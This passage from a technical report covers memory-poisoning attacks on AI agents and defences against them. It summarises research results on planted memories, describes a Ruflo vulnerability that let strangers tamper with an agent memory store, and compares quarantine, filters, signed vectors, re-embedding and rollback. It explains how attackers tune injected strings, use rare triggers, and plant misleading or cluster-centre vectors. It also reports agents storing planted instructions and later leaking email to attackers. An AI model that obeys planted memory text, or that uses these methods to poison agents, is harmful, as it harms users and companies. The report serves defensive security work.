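In MemoryOS, a single message controlled about a third of later answers on the subject. The MemGPT test reused a string tuned for MemoryOS, which formats its prompts differently, so a string tuned for MemGPT might work better.

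The effect weakened over time but lasted. In MemoryOS, the search returned the planted record for 61.4% of first questions on the subject, and for 35.4% of questions over the first 50. An ordinary paragraph on the same subject started almost as high, at 58.1%, but averaged 8.8% over 50 questions. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of interactions on the subject. After the attack, they added background conversations only about other subjects, so the planted record might drop out of the search results sooner for a user who often discusses the target subject.

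The attack also worked when the surrounding memories came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The agent gave the fixed answer to 46.0% of first questions about health and 40.7% of those about finance.

An attacker can deliver the same message through a compromised tool, such as one that fetches email. The record stays in memory even after someone repairs the tool.

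The attack in InjecMEM requires a copy of the agent's language model or a closely related one. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had no effect on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions, though tuning on two sizes together raised success on the largest to 64.2% once the search had returned the record. Joining three separately tuned strings worked on models from three different families, but InjecMEM did not test commercial models whose weights are secret. The attack also requires the memory system to keep the original wording, which many systems rewrite. The fixed answer in the experiments was an insult followed by a refusal to help, so they show control over what an agent writes but not over actions such as sending invoices.

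### Stored, retrieved and acted on

A planted memory can do harm only if the agent stores it, retrieves it later and acts on it. Studies measure different steps but sometimes use the same name for what they measure. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, measures all three steps, but its "attack success rate" is not comparable with those of the other two studies below.

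| Study | "Attack success rate" | "Retrieval success rate" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dash and colleagues | Attempts in which the agent stored the planted instruction | Stored instructions that changed the agent's behaviour in a later session |
| Tian and colleagues | Later answers that matched the attacker's text | Later questions for which the search returned the planted record |
| Yang and colleagues | Runs in which the agent obeyed the text in the session where it first read it | Later tasks for which the memory system returned the planted text |

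In MemoryGraft's best-known result, 10 poisoned records in a store of 110 accounted for 48% of what the agent retrieved, according to Sharma. They made up only 9% of the store, but the attacker had worded them to match common tasks. The 48% figure does not measure how often the agent followed the poisoned records.

In MemoryDojo, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read one poisoned tool result, such as a message that misrepresented what the user wanted, during its first task. It then did other tasks in the same field (office work, travel, banking or workplace chat). The table gives the results for five memory systems after a second model had refined the attack text for each one.

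| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the planted text | Later tasks for which it returned the text | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% |

Graphiti stored the text every time but returned it for fewer than a third of later tasks. It keeps a full account of each session, but its search returns short facts from that account, which can omit the planted instruction. Memora returned the text for nearly every task, yet the agent usually ignored it. Of the agents using the five systems, the one using Graphiti was the least affected, even though Graphiti would rank as the most vulnerable system if only storage were measured.

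The planted text can also spread. An agent that follows a false memory may save a record of what it did, and later searches can return this new record as well as the original. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems.

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested whether agents stored a planted instruction and whether they later acted on it, using 29 commercial model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first session, the agent read a fake compliance document that contained an instruction to forward outgoing email to an outside address. It did unrelated work in the next two sessions and received a request about a project email in the fourth. Seven of the 29 versions sent information to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 others did so less often. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the instruction.

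Three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs each, but the request asked only for a draft, and these models almost never sent any email. When Leong gave them the content and asked them to send it, they leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. A false memory can therefore seem harmless until the agent gets a task that uses it.

Leong's test made storage and retrieval easier than usual. The first request told the agent to look for compliance rules and save them, and two of the collection's three documents were malicious. The results are better evidence of what models do with a stored instruction than of how often an instruction would reach memory in a real company.

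Some models called the memory-saving function but did not save the attacker's address. In one set of tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a security warning instead. An investigator could not tell that warning from the attack if the audit log recorded only "Agent service added one memory". The log has to include the saved text or a reference to it.

Dash and colleagues found large differences between two agents that used the same language model. Hermes stored 66.7% of the planted instructions, and 64.7% of those affected a later session. For OpenClaw, the figures were 34.3% and 17.4%. When the two rates are combined for each type of attack and then averaged, about 43% of all attempts succeeded at both steps on Hermes, compared with 5% on OpenClaw. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its memories into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads them only when it decides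 to search.

### When legitimate memories dilute the attack

Many early tests began with an empty or nearly empty memory, which favours the attacker. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated a MINJA-style attack on a health-records agent with and without earlier memories.

| Model | Attack success with an empty memory | Attack success with six legitimate memories |
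| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

Only two of the six memories concerned the patient whose records the attacker wanted to misdirect. With GPT-4o-mini, they made the search less likely to return the false records. With Llama, the "injection success" rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples. The test used only one pair of patients and one target question, and the agent compared texts by edit distance instead of by embeddings.

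MemoryDojo shows a similar effect on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before running a mix of tasks from all four fields. The agent then carried out the attacker's goal in 5.3% of later tasks with Memora and in none with Letta, with the other three systems in between. Even a low rate per task can affect many users over time. With Memora, 45% of runs included at least one successful attack.

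Dilution is much weaker against an attack that uses a rare trigger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, planted one record in a store of up to 7,000 legitimate ones. When a request contained the trigger, the poisoned record was still the top result more than 95% of the time. Almost nothing else in the store resembles the attacker's unusual phrase, so the poisoned record has little competition, whereas a false note about invoices has to compete with legitimate notes about invoices. The attacker must still get the phrase into a later request, perhaps by putting it in a document that the user asks the agent to read.

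Rewriting memories before storage also stops some attacks. AgentPoison and MINJA succeeded in at most 14% of Wang and colleagues' tests on Mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from a conversation and discard the rest. Extraction often dropped the trigger or separated it from the false claim. The researchers' own attack puts the trigger and the false claim in one natural sentence and makes the trigger look like a name, which a summary usually keeps. It succeeded in 77–95% of tests on the same systems.

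A company can't rely on legitimate memories to dilute false ones, and a newly installed agent has few legitimate memories. For the first few weeks, it may have only one legitimate note about where to send invoices, or none.

### Write permissions by source

Every note reaches the database through one service account, whether it came from the owner, a web page or an email. Separating these sources would let ordinary access control treat them differently. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark that shares its name with Wang and colleagues' attack, found that content from tools and other agents corrupted behaviour more often than content from users. This is a reason to give tool output fewer rights than user content.

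For example, the agent's software could use one service account to save what the owner types and another to save what it learns from email, websites and tools. The second account would be able to write only to a quarantine table. In PostgreSQL, the GRANT command is enough to keep that account out of the main table. The agent could still search the quarantine table for background, but its software would not let a quarantined note change a payment address or create a standing instruction until the owner approved the note. The email about Dana Osei's new address would go into quarantine, and the owner's original instruction would stay in force.

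The difficult part is deciding where a note came from. Dash and colleagues point out that a language model can't reliably track the source of each statement when text from several sources shares one prompt. The software therefore has to assign the label, and the safe rule is to give a new note the label of the least trusted text in the prompt. If the agent reads email in most sessions, this rule quarantines many genuine instructions. Extracting notes from the owner's messages in a separate model call, with no outside text in the prompt, would avoid much of this but add an extra call.

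The agent must also keep labels when it summarises old notes, or a quarantined claim could return in a trusted summary. Source permissions do not stop a malicious employee who is entitled to write to a shared memory. For that case, the MINJA paper recommends isolating memories and using strong user authentication. Dash and colleagues recommend isolating sources and recording provenance, but they did not measure how well either works.

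### Filters and review before storage

Many companies use filters that look for prompt injection, text intended to give a model unauthorised instructions. In June 2026, Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters against planted memories. The other studies used their own attacks to test filters.

| Filter | Effect on the attack | Effect on harmless text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor, Dash and colleagues | Detected 67.7% | Flagged 1.0% |
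| CommandSans, Dash and colleagues | Detected 52.3% | Flagged 45.0% |
| PIGuard, Dash and colleagues | Detected 38.3% | Flagged 0.3% |
| DataFilter, Dash and colleagues | Detected 23.0% | Flagged 53.3% |
| PromptGuard, Tian and colleagues | Cut overall success from 35.6% to 26.7% | Blocked none |
| Filter for unusual wording, Tian and colleagues | Stopped it completely | Blocked 71.8% |
| Strict filter for unusual wording, Wang and colleagues | Left 40% success | Accuracy on normal questions was 71%, against 86% with a loose filter |

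PromptArmor had the best overall balance, but its detection rate fell from 84.4% for attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit instructions, to 42.5% for false statements that looked like ordinary facts. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. "Dana Osei has a new address" contains no suspicious instruction and would be legitimate if true, so a filter that reads only the sentence cannot distinguish a planted version from a real one.

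A capable model can sometimes resist false memories better when it decides what to store. Wang and colleagues tested their attack on the Hermes agent, in which the main model controls its own memory. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent stored the false record in 20% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 12%. When separate software wrote the memories and Claude only answered questions, the attack succeeded in 88%. The two tests used different agents, so the model's role may not explain the whole difference. Other models in Hermes were far less selective about what they stored, and the attack succeeded in 71–100% of attempts.

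Reviewing notes one at a time also misses some attacks. Yang and colleagues note that some records in the *MemPoison* benchmark become harmful only in combination with others, or when a later event triggers them. In this benchmark, undefended agents followed the attacker in 55–67% of cases. A defence that cleans up memories reduced this to 27%, but only to 37% at the hardest level.

For a small firm, the most practical review is for the agent to ask the owner before saving anything that changes a payment detail, an email address or a standing instruction. The owner can call Dana Osei to check, which no filter can do. Asking about every new note would soon annoy people, and they would probably start approving notes without reading them.

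Waiting to intervene until the agent uses a memory is riskier. Leong tested six defences on nine open models that had already stored the false instruction. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions protected none of the seven models whose results were reproducible. Removing the agent's ability to recall saved facts stopped the attack on all seven, but it also removes the main benefit of memory. In a further test, three models found the original malicious document again and rebuilt the instruction from it, so an operator who deletes a false memory also needs to find and remove its source.

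### SMSR's certified bound

Sharma's proposed defence, SMSR, limits how much one false record can influence an answer. It cryptographically signs every memory the agent saves and ignores unsigned records, including any that an intruder inserts directly into the database. Signatures don't stop the false note from the email, because the agent's software signs that note like any other. In Sharma's tests, attacks through permitted writes still succeeded 93–100% of the time when signatures were the only defence.

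SMSR therefore adds random sampling. For each question, it retrieves m candidate records, draws k of them at random, and prompts the language model to answer from that sample. It repeats the draw five times. A second model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR returns an answer with the most common label.

If t of the candidates are false, the chance that one sample avoids them all is

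C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from m. With 20 candidates, samples of five and one false record, this is 15/20, or 0.75. Each sample therefore has a chance of q = 0.25 of including the false record. In the worst case, the model believes the record whenever it sees it, and the attacker wins if at least three of the five samples include it. The probability of that is

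10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The certified bound is 10.4%, and in 450 trials with one false record, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. Sharma also ran a more realistic test, in which the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the false record itself. There, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of false records grows.

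| False records among the candidates | Bound with 20 candidates | Candidates needed for a bound of 10% or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 68.4% | 57 |

An attacker who can send one email can usually send three, so an operator who wants to rely on the bound has to reject near-duplicates and limit how many memories each source can add.

The proof also assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes to win. As Sharma describes the procedure, the most common label wins, so two malicious answers, two correct ones and one "neither" would produce a tie. An operator can make this assumption hold by returning no answer unless one label has at least three votes.

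The labelling is a bigger problem because Sharma's test questions had known right and wrong answers. In a real company, the second model may have no independent way to tell whether an invoice address is genuine. If it could reliably recognise a malicious answer, the software could reject it without a vote.

SMSR makes ten model calls per question, compared with one for an undefended agent, although running them in parallel keeps the delay to about twice the normal time. In Sharma's tests, the agent's accuracy on normal questions fell from 90% to 85%. The loss could be much larger for an agent that remembers one-off facts, because the sampling treats true and false records alike. If just one of the 20 candidates gives Dana Osei's real address, that record will also appear in three or more samples only about 10% of the time. SMSR is therefore better suited to company policies that several records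 confirm than to personal details the agent has heard once.

A simpler defence, modelled on an earlier system called A-MemGuard, held the attack to 3.8% in the same test but has no certified bound. It compares the agent's answer with the one the model gives without any memories, and uses the memory-free answer if the two differ. But a language model can't give Dana Osei's address without the agent's memory, so this check could reject the true note as readily as the false one. Sharma does not report how often the check rejected true notes.

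## Checking stored memories for tampering: Ruflo, signed vectors and recomputation

An intruder who can write to the memory store can add false memories without tricking the agent, and those memories remain after the operator has blocked the intruder's access. A flaw disclosed in July 2026 left some operators of Ruflo, an open-source platform that coordinates groups of AI agents, with this problem.

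Ruflo's agents call their tools through a bridge based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Before version 3.16.3, the default installation accepted requests to this bridge without a login, according to *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. A stranger could run commands inside the bridge's container, read the operator's keys for AI services, and write false patterns into AgentDB, the store that Ruflo's agents learn from. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports that the bridge exposed 233 tools and that false patterns could change the answers all users received. An intruder could also clear the command history, which investigators would normally want to see.

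Noma Security, which found the flaw, disclosed it on June 30, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) listed no exploitation as of July 9. This gives little assurance to an operator whose bridge had been open for months, because nobody may have checked for exploitation.

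The new version accepts only local connections by default, requires a login for public access and turns off the command tool. It can't identify which stored patterns are false. Mote's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* quotes Ruflo's guidance: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning." The guidance tells operators to audit AgentDB and remove poisoned entries, but this is hard to do well. Mote points out that the agents may have summarised a planted instruction, copied it or merged it into another pattern, and that a team may never be able to prove it has found every trace.

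### What a memory log has to record

An ordinary audit log shows which account read or wrote data, and when. After an intrusion, the team also needs to know what the account wrote and what happened to that data afterward.

| Question | Typical entry in an ordinary audit log | What a memory log should contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the note come from? | Agent service added one record | The user, the conversation, and any email, web page or tool that supplied the claim |
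| What changed? | Agent service updated one record | The text, vector and permissions before and after |
| Which answers did it influence? | Agent service ran a top-5 search | The five records, their versions and ranks, and the prompt they entered |
| What happened next? | No entry | Emails, payments and other tool calls, and any new memories |

In their paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging each retrieved document's identifier and rank, a hash of the retrieved text, and its source, author and age. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing one character changes the hash, so the team can see that a note has changed even if the log doesn't contain its text. The paper also recommends recording when an agent's output becomes the input to a later step, which is how a false note leads to a false summary. The paper doesn't test how many attacks such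 a log would reveal.

A hash can show that a note has changed but can't restore it. To restore it, the operator has to keep the earlier text in the log, which makes the log a second copy of whatever users have told the agent. If only managers may read the note about the engineers' raise, only managers and investigators should be able to read its old versions. When someone asks the company to erase a note, the company has to erase the old versions too.

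Keeping old versions in a separate, restricted store and logging only references to them would limit the copying. A log entry could then record that a prompt contained version 3 of note 5127, and an investigator with permission could look up the text. This also saves space when one note appears in hundreds of prompts.

Logging hashes is safer than logging text, but someone who reads the log can still check a guess by hashing a sentence such as "Company A to acquire Company B" and looking for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key, which the operator should store separately from the log.

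### Keeping the intruder out of the log

In Ruflo's case, the intruder could have erased evidence on the same server. The memory log should therefore be in a separate account that lets the agent's software add entries but not change or delete them. The operator can also link the entries so that later changes are visible:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Each hash depends on all the entries before it, so changing entry 200 changes every hash from h₂₀₀ onwards. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to another system. If h₅₀₀ no longer matches the copy, someone has altered one of the first 500 entries.

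Even a protected log misses events that aren't sent to it. Because Qdrant hadn't logged reads, it couldn't tell whether the intruders had copied the user directory. An intruder who edits database files directly also leaves no trace in a log written by the agent's software. To find such edits, the operator has to compare the stored memories with the log, or sign each memory when the agent saves it and check the signature later.

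### How to sign a memory

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used vector-search products: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and the FAISS library. None had a built-in way to check the contents of stored vectors or to keep a tamper-evident history of changes. Pinecone and Weaviate logged access by default, while Qdrant and Milvus did so only if the operator turned logging on. The survey relies on vendors' documentation and doesn't count checks operators built themselves. It also lists Chroma as having access control, although Chroma removed its built-in login in version 1.0.0.

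Wanger found that someone with permission to add records could hide other data inside embeddings without visibly affecting searches, and that statistical checks could not reliably detect it. The proposed defence, VectorPin, attaches a digital signature to each vector. For the note "Send monthly invoices to Dana Osei, accountant", it works as follows:

1. The embedding model computes the note's vector.
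2. The software computes one hash of the text and another of the vector, using a fixed byte format so that programs in different languages get the same result.
3. It puts both hashes in a short header with the name of the embedding model, the number of dimensions and the time. It can add other fields, such as the record's identifier and tenant.
4. It signs the header with a private key and saves the header, the signature and the key's identifier beside the vector.
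5. When the agent retrieves the note, the software checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the text and vector again, and compares the results with the header.

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can create one. VectorPin distinguishes several kinds of failure, which need different responses.

| Failure | What it can mean for the invoice note |
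| --- | --- |
| Unknown key | Someone outside the company signed it |
| Invalid signature | Someone changed the header, for example its date |
| Vector doesn't match | Someone replaced the vector to change which requests find the note |
| Text doesn't match | Someone replaced Dana Osei's name, or a software update changed the formatting |
| Wrong model | The store contains vectors from two embedding models |

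Wanger recommends checking signatures before retrieved text reaches the language model and rechecking the whole store hourly or nightly. The full check would find altered records that no query has retrieved yet. A record that fails should be quarantined until someone can restore it from the original source. This is easy for a staff handbook, but the source of an agent's memory may be a conversation that the company has deleted.

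### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that a key holder approved these bytes. In Ruflo's case, an intruder could read keys stored in the bridge's environment, so a signing key kept there would have given no protection. Wanger recommends a key-management service that never releases the private key. The intruder then can't steal the key, but someone who controls the agent's server may still be able to have the service sign a false note.

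The signer also supplies the time in the header, so a thief with the key can backdate a new note to before the intrusion. An entry in the separate log would show when the note really arrived.

By default, VectorPin doesn't tie a signature to a particular record. Suppose an old note with a valid signature names the firm's previous accountant. An intruder could copy that note, its vector and its signature over the note about Osei, and the copy would pass every check. Wanger reserves optional fields for the record, collection and tenant, and is considering making them standard. Even with these fields, an intruder could restore an old version of the same record. To catch this, the operator needs a version number in the signed header and a separate list of current versions. The same list would reveal a deleted note, which leaves no signature to check.

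The signature also covers only what is in the header. If the header leaves out a note's permissions, an intruder can make a private note readable by all staff without invalidating the signature. The header should also include the note's source, or an intruder could relabel a stranger's email as an instruction from the owner.

The text hash creates a risk when the store holds vectors without their text. Someone who steals a vector can use vec2text to reconstruct most of the note, then use the hash to correct the mistakes. If the only mistake is one wrong digit in a nine-digit account number, there are 9 × 9 = 81 alternatives to try. VectorPin uses an ordinary hash, so an operator who keeps text out of the vector store should keep these headers out of it too.

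*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, includes signed embeddings and signed provenance in a larger set of defences. Combining them with other defences is sensible because a signature reliably exposes later changes to the text or vector if the key is safe, but can't show that the vector was correct when it was signed.

### Does the vector match the text?

*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines what happens when the signer is the attacker. It covers small offline devices that receive signed updates containing text and ready-made vectors. The publisher supplies the vectors because computing them on the device is slow. In the researchers' earlier work, embedding 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, took about 29 minutes.

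A dishonest employee of the publisher can send harmless text with misleading vectors. The signature is valid, and a reviewer who reads only the text finds nothing wrong. For an agent, the equivalent would be a true note about printer paper whose vector makes it appear whenever someone asks about invoices.

The device can check for this by computing its own embedding of the text and comparing it with the supplied vector. It can't require an exact match, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the processor, the software and how many texts the computer embeds at once (the batch size). Feretzakis and Papaspyridis confirmed that common ways of running embedding models don't give identical results across batch sizes or types of processor.

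A verifier can allow for this with a tolerance. It accepts a stored vector v if

cos(v, φ(x)) ≥ τ,

where φ(x) is the vector it computes from the text x, and τ is slightly below 1. In terms of angles, an attacker can turn the vector by up to α = arccos τ and still pass.

Whether that is enough to mislead a search depends on how close the competing records are. Let θ₁ be the angle between the request and the right record, and θ₂ the angle between the request and the nearest other record. By turning the other record's vector towards the request, the attacker reduces its angle to θ₂ − α. It then ranks first if

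θ₂ − α < θ₁, or θ₂ − θ₁ < α.

The difference θ₂ − θ₁ is the query's margin. An attacker could hijack the queries with margins smaller than α, so an operator can calculate their share from a log of real queries without running an attack.

In the invoice example, the request and the note about Osei have a cosine of 0.96, or an angle of 16.3°. Suppose a note about the previous accountant is at 20°, a margin of 3.7°. With τ = 0.99, the attacker can turn that note's vector by up to 8.1°, enough to rank it first. With τ = 0.999, the limit is 2.6°, so the attack fails. If the attacker can also turn the Osei note's vector away from the request, the two rotations total up to 5.1° and the attack succeeds.

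### How much a tolerance gives away

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured margins in five collections of questions and documents with two embedding models. Up to 5.5% of queries were exposed under an idealised tolerance that allowed only for rounding differences. Most of these queries involved exact duplicates, where changing the order does little harm. Without duplicates, the share was at most 1.2% in any collection.

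The tolerance has to be much wider if the publisher and the device use different arithmetic. Small devices often run models with 8-bit numbers to save time, while a publisher may use 32-bit ones. When the researchers compared the two and set the tolerance to accept 99.9% of the honest vectors, 98–100% of queries were exposed.

These figures describe what an attacker could do to each query separately by changing one vector for it, so they don't mean that one altered store would mislead nearly every search at once. They also exclude queries for which the right record didn't rank first before the attack. In one collection, these were 22% or 30% of the answerable questions, depending on the model. An agent that reads the top five notes may still see the right one after the attack.

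To measure the harm directly, the researchers ran a language model on the Raspberry Pi and added an editorial note that would not normally have reached the prompt. When they gave the note a misleading vector that passed the 8-bit tolerance, the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

The tolerance also matters to operators who add noise to their vectors to protect against vec2text. Noise of λ = 0.01 gives a 768-dimensional vector a cosine of about 0.96 with the original. A verifier that tolerates this much noise also lets an attacker change the vector's direction by up to about 16°. The operator should therefore check the vectors before adding noise, and sign the noisy versions if it needs to check them later.

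### Checking compressed vectors

Many databases save memory by storing vectors in compressed form. The more a vector loses in compression, the wider the tolerance has to be.

| Storage format | Queries exposed with a tolerance check |
| --- | --- |
| 8 bits per number | 2–15% |
| 4 bits per number | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation, which replaces each section of a vector with the nearest entry in a list | About 100% |
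| 1 bit per number | 100% |

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also attacked a FAISS index of 57,638 documents that used product quantisation. Every altered vector passed the tolerance check, and the attacker's chosen document came first for 25% of the target queries. That rate is well below the theoretical 100%, partly because promoting one particular document is harder than promoting whichever competitor is closest.

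The verifier instead embeds the text, compresses the result the same way the database does, and checks whether it gets the same code. Compression usually removes small rounding differences. They can change the code only near a boundary between two codes, for example when the boundary is 0.5 and the publisher's computer gets 0.50001 but the verifier's gets 0.49999.

For values this close to a boundary, the verifier accepts either neighbouring code. An attacker can't exploit this, because the verifier determines which values are borderline and replaces the stored code with its own. This method accepted every unaltered vector in the samples on three kinds of computer and blocked every altered vector in the FAISS test. The verifier needs a trusted copy of the embedding model and, for product quantisation, of the list of entries.

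Verification puts a noticeable load on a small device. Running it on the Raspberry Pi's processor slowed the language model's text generation by 23–31%. At the speed of the researchers' earlier test, embedding 8,000 memories would take about four hours. Ordinary servers are much faster and, at the speed of the CAPRISE tests, would take about five seconds.

For a store of that size, the operator may be able to skip the comparison, embed all the text again on a trusted machine and replace every vector, which removes any misleading ones. The operator should keep the old vectors if it wants to check whether someone altered them. An operator that uses an outside embedding service has to send all the notes to that service again, and can't repeat the original calculation if the provider has withdrawn the model.

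The study doesn't cover changes to the text or to the index structure. In an HNSW graph, an intruder could remove the links to the note about Osei, so that searches rarely reach it even though its text, vector and signature are intact. Rebuilding the graph from checked vectors would repair this.

### Vectors that turn up in every search

An attacker can plant vectors designed to appear in as many searches as possible, without knowing what users will ask. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the Black-Hole attack.

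Stored vectors usually form clusters by subject, and the space at the centre of each cluster is almost empty. A vector planted there is closer to most members of the cluster than they are to one another. If the vectors in a large cluster have an average cosine similarity of c with each other, their similarity with the centre is about √c, so an average of 0.36 gives 0.6. A search on the same subject is therefore likely to return the planted vector before any genuine note.

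When planted vectors made up about 1% of the store, they appeared in roughly 30% of top-ten results if the attacker put them at the centre of the store, and in about 80% if the attacker spread them over the centres of the clusters. In the strongest test, the attack affected 94.4% of queries. An attacker who could export only a tenth of the stored vectors was more than half as effective as one who could export them all. Li and colleagues also describe attackers who estimate the centres from public questions, or who publish datasets containing planted vectors and wait for companies to load them.

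One percent of a memory store can be a large number of records. In a store of 8,000 memories, it means 80 new records, which should stand out in a write log. In a store of a million, it means 10,000.

Li and colleagues found that methods that reduce the influence of central vectors either made searches much less accurate or gave little protection, and that filters for suspicious vectors stopped only some versions of the attack. Re-embedding the text should be more dependable, because an attacker chooses these vectors for their position and they seldom match the attached text. Operators can also search the log for a single document that dominates results in unrelated sessions, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Some genuine notes do this too, such as one giving the company's name and address, so a person has to review any matches.

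This attack requires write access to the database, which an intruder had in Ruflo, or a way to supply vectors that the company loads without checking. An outsider who only sends the agent messages or emails can't normally carry it out, because the agent's own software computes the vectors.

### A false memory that passes both checks

The false note from the stranger's email passes both checks because the agent's own software computes the correct vector for "Dana Osei has a new address for invoices" and signs it with the company's key.

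| Event | Signature check | Re-embedding the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder replaces a note's vector | Fails | Fails if the change exceeds the tolerance |
| An intruder replaces a note's text and computes a matching vector | Fails | Passes |
| An authorised publisher supplies a misleading vector | Passes | Fails if the change exceeds the tolerance |
| An intruder restores an old signed version of the same note | Passes, unless the software also checks version numbers | Passes |
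| An agent saves a false claim from an email | Passes | Passes |

The source field is the most useful part of the signed header for dealing with the false claim in the email, because the agent's software can use it to keep the note in quarantine. If the owner later learns that the email was fraudulent, the company can search for every other memory from the same sender.

### Rolling back without losing everything

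Mote favours a clean rebuild when a team can't tell which memories are sound, but argues that companies can't do this every time they have a doubt. Versioning is less drastic. The store keeps the old version of a note each time it changes, so the team can restore the memory as it was at a chosen time.

Suppose an intruder enters on July 3 and the team finds out on July 20. Restoring the July 2 version removes everything the intruder planted, but also 17 days of genuine memories, or 340 notes if the agent normally saves 20 a day. The team can recover some by checking each note's source and adding back those it can confirm. If the intruder could sign records during that period, a valid signature doesn't prove a note is genuine, so the team should revoke the signing key and check notes against something else, such as the original conversation or the separate log.

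The team often won't know when the intrusion began. A Ruflo bridge might have been open since installation, in which case no version is certain to be clean. The team then has to start from the false memories it can identify and trace what the agent derived from them.

The log makes this possible if it records which memories entered each prompt and which new memories came out. The team starts with the set D₀, which contains the known false notes, and repeats

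Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ + all memories that the agent wrote from prompts containing anything in Dᵢ

until the set stops growing. If the false address entered a prompt that produced a weekly summary, the summary joins the set. If the summary later helped produce a list of suppliers' contacts, the list joins too.

This method can also find accurate summaries, because an agent that retrieves five notes for every request may ignore the false one when it summarizes another subject. The team should therefore hide the whole set from searches, then review it. It can delete the false notes and rebuild the mixed summaries from their remaining sources. *Forgetful but Faithful* keeps links from summaries to their sources for the same purpose.

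The method can also miss copies that left the store and came back. If the agent wrote the false address in a spreadsheet and read the spreadsheet a week later, the log may show the spreadsheet as an independent source. Searching for the exact address would find such copies, and a similarity search for the false claim would find many reworded versions. The team should run the similarity search on rebuilt vectors, since an intruder could have changed a note's vector to hide it.

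Some vector indexes only mark a record as deleted and keep its data until the next clean-up. Caches may still return the false note, and restoring an old backup could bring it back. The company needs to keep a list of deleted record identifiers and delete those records again after every restoration. It may want to keep one sealed copy of the false notes as evidence, outside any store that an agent can search.

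Rolling back the memory doesn't recall invoices the agent has already sent. The action log should show which ones went to the false address, so the firm can warn its customers, contact its bank if necessary and send those invoices to Dana Osei.
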